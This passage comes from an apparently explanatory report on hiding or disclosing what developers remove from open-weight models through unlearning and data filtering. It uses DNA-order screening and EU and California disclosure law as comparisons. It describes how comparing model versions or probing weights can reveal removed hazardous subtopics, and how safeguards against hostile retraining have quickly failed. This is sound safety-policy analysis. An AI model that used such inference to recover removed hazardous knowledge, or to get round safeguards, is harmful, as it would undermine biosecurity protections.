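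One proposed remedy is to train the model on plausible alternatives, so that it becomes uncertain about the answer. The analogy is to a yes-or-no test, which is as informative when it is always wrong as when it is always right, because people can reverse its answers, but reveals nothing when it is right half the time.

Mou and colleagues did not test the proposal, and there is reason to doubt that it would hide a removal from someone with the weights. Their unlearned models already tended to give plausible wrong answers, but the gradients still identified the forgotten question. Golatkar and colleagues had also found that an image classifier's unusual uncertainty about forgotten pictures revealed which pictures it had forgotten. To hide a removal, a method would have to make the model as uncertain about the removed subject as it is about subjects it never learned, which is harder than just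 making it uncertain.

Plausible falsehoods also harm honest users more than gaps do, because a student may believe a confident wrong answer but will look elsewhere if the model gives none. Casper and colleagues add that current methods of teaching models false beliefs are hard to scale and have side effects on related knowledge.

### Versions that are already public

The experiments described earlier give developers good reason not to publish two versions of a model that differ only in one removal. A developer can instead publish only the filtered or unlearned model and combine any later removal with a major update. Safety researchers lose most from this, because pairs such as the *Deep Ignorance* models are the best way to measure what a removal does. Developers could let vetted researchers use the unfiltered model on a server, but the researchers could not examine its weights freely.

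Waiting for a major update also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the current model for longer. That adds little risk if the model's weights are public, because anyone who wants the knowledge can keep the old copy anyway.

None of these practices can undo an earlier release that people have already downloaded. Removing a wider area of knowledge makes it harder to infer what the developer considers hazardous by comparing the two versions, but the earlier version still contains the removed knowledge.

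The best time to find an unexpected hazard is before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a small group or keeps the model on its own servers, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts the safeguards before publishing the weights. If testers find a problem during this stage, the developer can remove the relevant knowledge from the model, and the public will have no earlier version to compare with the released one.

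### Two ways to screen DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar choice between secrecy and openness. To avoid supplying part of a dangerous organism, a company can check each requested genetic sequence against a database of hazardous ones. No country required this by law when Wheeler, Carter and colleagues wrote *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). They warn that a carefully selected database could itself show malicious people how to cause harm.

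SecureDNA, a system launched in 2022 to screen DNA orders, keeps its database of hazards secret from the DNA companies that use it. A company's software splits an order into fragments and disguises them. Several independent servers, each holding part of a secret key, turn every disguised fragment into a code. The system looks up the codes in the database, which is encoded with the same key. The servers never receive the undisguised order, and the company learns only whether something matched.

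According to SecureDNA, the database holds fragments chosen at random from critical regions of hazardous sequences, so people trying to evade the check cannot know which fragments it covers. The database also includes randomly chosen altered fragments that would probably still work, excluding any that match legitimate sequences in a public genetic database.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) released its screening tool, the Common Mechanism, as free, open-source software in May 2024, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding Gene Synthesis*. The developers also planned to publish the first versions of the tool's databases.

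Wheeler and colleagues, who helped to design the tool, give several reasons for this. Free software lets small companies start screening, and running it in-house keeps customers' orders confidential. Governments and companies abroad had found it hard to trust American tools developed in private, but anyone can inspect this one. Outsiders can also find and report its weaknesses. Wheeler and colleagues concede that malicious people could study the code to design sequences that evade screening, but expect the gain from wider use to outweigh this risk.

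The database's developers could publish it safely because it contains only sequences that come from officially regulated organisms and toxins and were already in public databases of hazards. They consider the remaining information hazard minimal. Limiting the database this way means the tool covers only a fraction of the sequences that people could misuse. For future databases that go beyond the regulated organisms, they suggest giving access only to approved users.

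### What carries over to open weights

SecureDNA can keep its hazard list secret because users can reach it only through servers. Open weights have no such barrier, and the pattern of poor answers from a downloaded model reflects its hazard list.

The closest equivalent in biology is a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine. Wheeler and colleagues say that most manufacturers expect these machines to send each sequence to an outside server for checking before making it. Developers could attach a similar check to an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can trivially disable safeguards that sit outside the model.

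Cryptography could still help during training, while the developer controls the computers. Several companies could filter their training data against a shared encrypted list without seeing its entries. But the knowledge gaps common to their published models would gradually expose the list.

A developer can also pick the extra subtopics at random from a set of plausible neighbours. This gives observers no pattern to interpret, although the formula above still limits how much it can hide.

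IBBIS's rule applies best to open-weight models because it doesn't depend on controlling the user. A developer can openly remove knowledge of whatever official bodies already regulate and publish the list for outsiders to check. Hazards not on that list need restricted access or wider removal. The analogy is weaker for biological techniques, which the official lists mostly don't cover.

### What secrecy costs

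When a developer describes a removal only vaguely, outsiders have to take its word that the removal works, and experience with other safeguards suggests that they shouldn't. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often report that their defences withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams tested such defences, even the best lasted only a few hundred steps. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release.

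If every developer withholds its forget set and test questions, outside researchers have to write their own, and they cannot tell whether a safeguard failed or never covered their questions. Many researchers were in that position before the WMDP benchmark was released. Attackers need to find only one weakness and can do so without a good benchmark, so a shortage of test material probably hurts defenders more.

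Ordinary users also lose out when developers don't disclose what they excluded. A plant virologist who gets poor results from Evo 2 can read that its developers left plant viruses out of its training data. Without that disclosure, the virologist might have wasted weeks looking for a mistake in the experiment.

Secrecy also protects developers from scrutiny of what they censor. A company could remove criticism of itself or a politically awkward subject and describe the whole removal as a safety measure. Even well-meaning reviewers tend to remove too much. James Diggans, a biosecurity specialist in the DNA synthesis industry, said in remarks reported by the US National Academies that reviewers looking for information hazards disagreed widely. The most cautious ones could have an outsized influence, because material was cut from a publication until every reviewer was satisfied. Diggans called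 for more formal norms about what counts as a significant hazard. Without them, the most cautious reviewers may determine what goes into a secret forget set.

The strongest argument for auditors is that they can notice when the knowledge removed for safety reasons includes a subject that doesn't belong there, though they can't restore the test material that other researchers lose.

### What the law requires

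Neither of the two main laws on disclosing training data requires developers to list what they excluded. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain.

One part of the template covers the removal of illegal content, such as terrorist material. Developers must describe their measures in general terms but need not detail internal practices. Most of the biology that worries safety researchers is lawful science, so a developer who filtered it out would probably not have to disclose the filtering there.

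Other parts of the template might reveal a little. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part, though a phrase such as "filtered for quality and safety" might be enough. Large companies must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount collected. Readers might notice if a well-known scientific site were missing.

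The template may require developers who use unlearning to disclose more than those who filter. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Filtering takes hazardous text out of the training data, but many unlearning methods train the model on that text to suppress the knowledge in it. Read literally, the template therefore requires some description of the forget set, although a general one is enough for private data that isn't publicly known. The European Commission set August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

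The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) comes closer to requiring disclosure of exclusions. Developers must say whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and why. A company that filtered out virology would have to say that it had filtered the data, and presumably that it did so for safety, but the text doesn't clearly require it to name virology. Conventus Law notes that the act, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires only a "high-level" summary and doesn't define "high-level". The act also provides no compliance mechanism and no protection for trade secrets.

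The California law also applies to updates that materially change what a model does, and to people who substantially modify someone else's model. A developer who removed a subtopic from a published model might therefore have to post new documentation, which would help outsiders work out when the model changed.

Both laws allow developers to name only a domain. They give developers little reason to disclose a surprising subtopic and do little to help the public check a vague claim.

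### One release, three plans

Suppose a developer is about to publish its first open-weight model. Biology again has 1,000 subtopics. Nine are on public hazard lists, and private tests have convinced the developer that a tenth, which is on no list, is also dangerous. The developer has decided to remove all ten and is considering three plans:

- **Full list:** remove exactly ten subtopics and name them all.
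- **Domain only:** remove the same ten, announce only that the model lacks hazardous biology, and give auditors the list.
- **Wider removal:** also remove 39 harmless neighbours of the tenth subtopic, make the same vague announcement, and give auditors the details.

Assume that 20 capable adversaries read the announcement and that two of them also test the weights on every subtopic. Each adversary who identifies the tenth subtopic has a 1% chance of pursuing it. Under the wider removal, an adversary has the same chance of acting but has to pick one of 40 gaps at random. (All these figures are invented.)

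| | Full list | Domain only | Wider removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from the announcement | About 10 bits | Almost none | Almost none |
| Signal from thorough tests of the weights | Nothing further | About 10 bits | About 4.6 bits |
| Chance that someone pursues the tenth subtopic | 18% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Harmless subtopics lost | None | None | 39 |
| Who can check the whole removal | Anyone | Auditors | Auditors |

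Not naming the tenth subtopic accounts for most of the reduction in risk. It lowers the chance by 16 percentage points without making the model less useful, but the public can no longer fully check the removal. Publishing the full list would make sense only if publicity helped defenders a great deal, for instance because a vaccine programme needed public support. Otherwise the developer could warn health agencies privately.

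Removing the 39 neighbours lowers the chance by about two more percentage points, which is worthwhile if the expected harm from someone pursuing the tenth subtopic is more than about 50 times the value of the lost knowledge. That could easily be true of a subtopic that might contribute to a pandemic, but probably not of one that might cause a small local incident. The advantage shrinks if adversaries can tell which of the 40 gaps is the dangerous one.

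If the developer has already published a version that lacks only the nine listed subtopics, an update that removed only the tenth would single it out. Removing the neighbours too would produce 40 new gaps instead of one, but the old version could still answer questions about all of them. The developer would probably do better to wait for its next major model and leave the whole area out of the training data.
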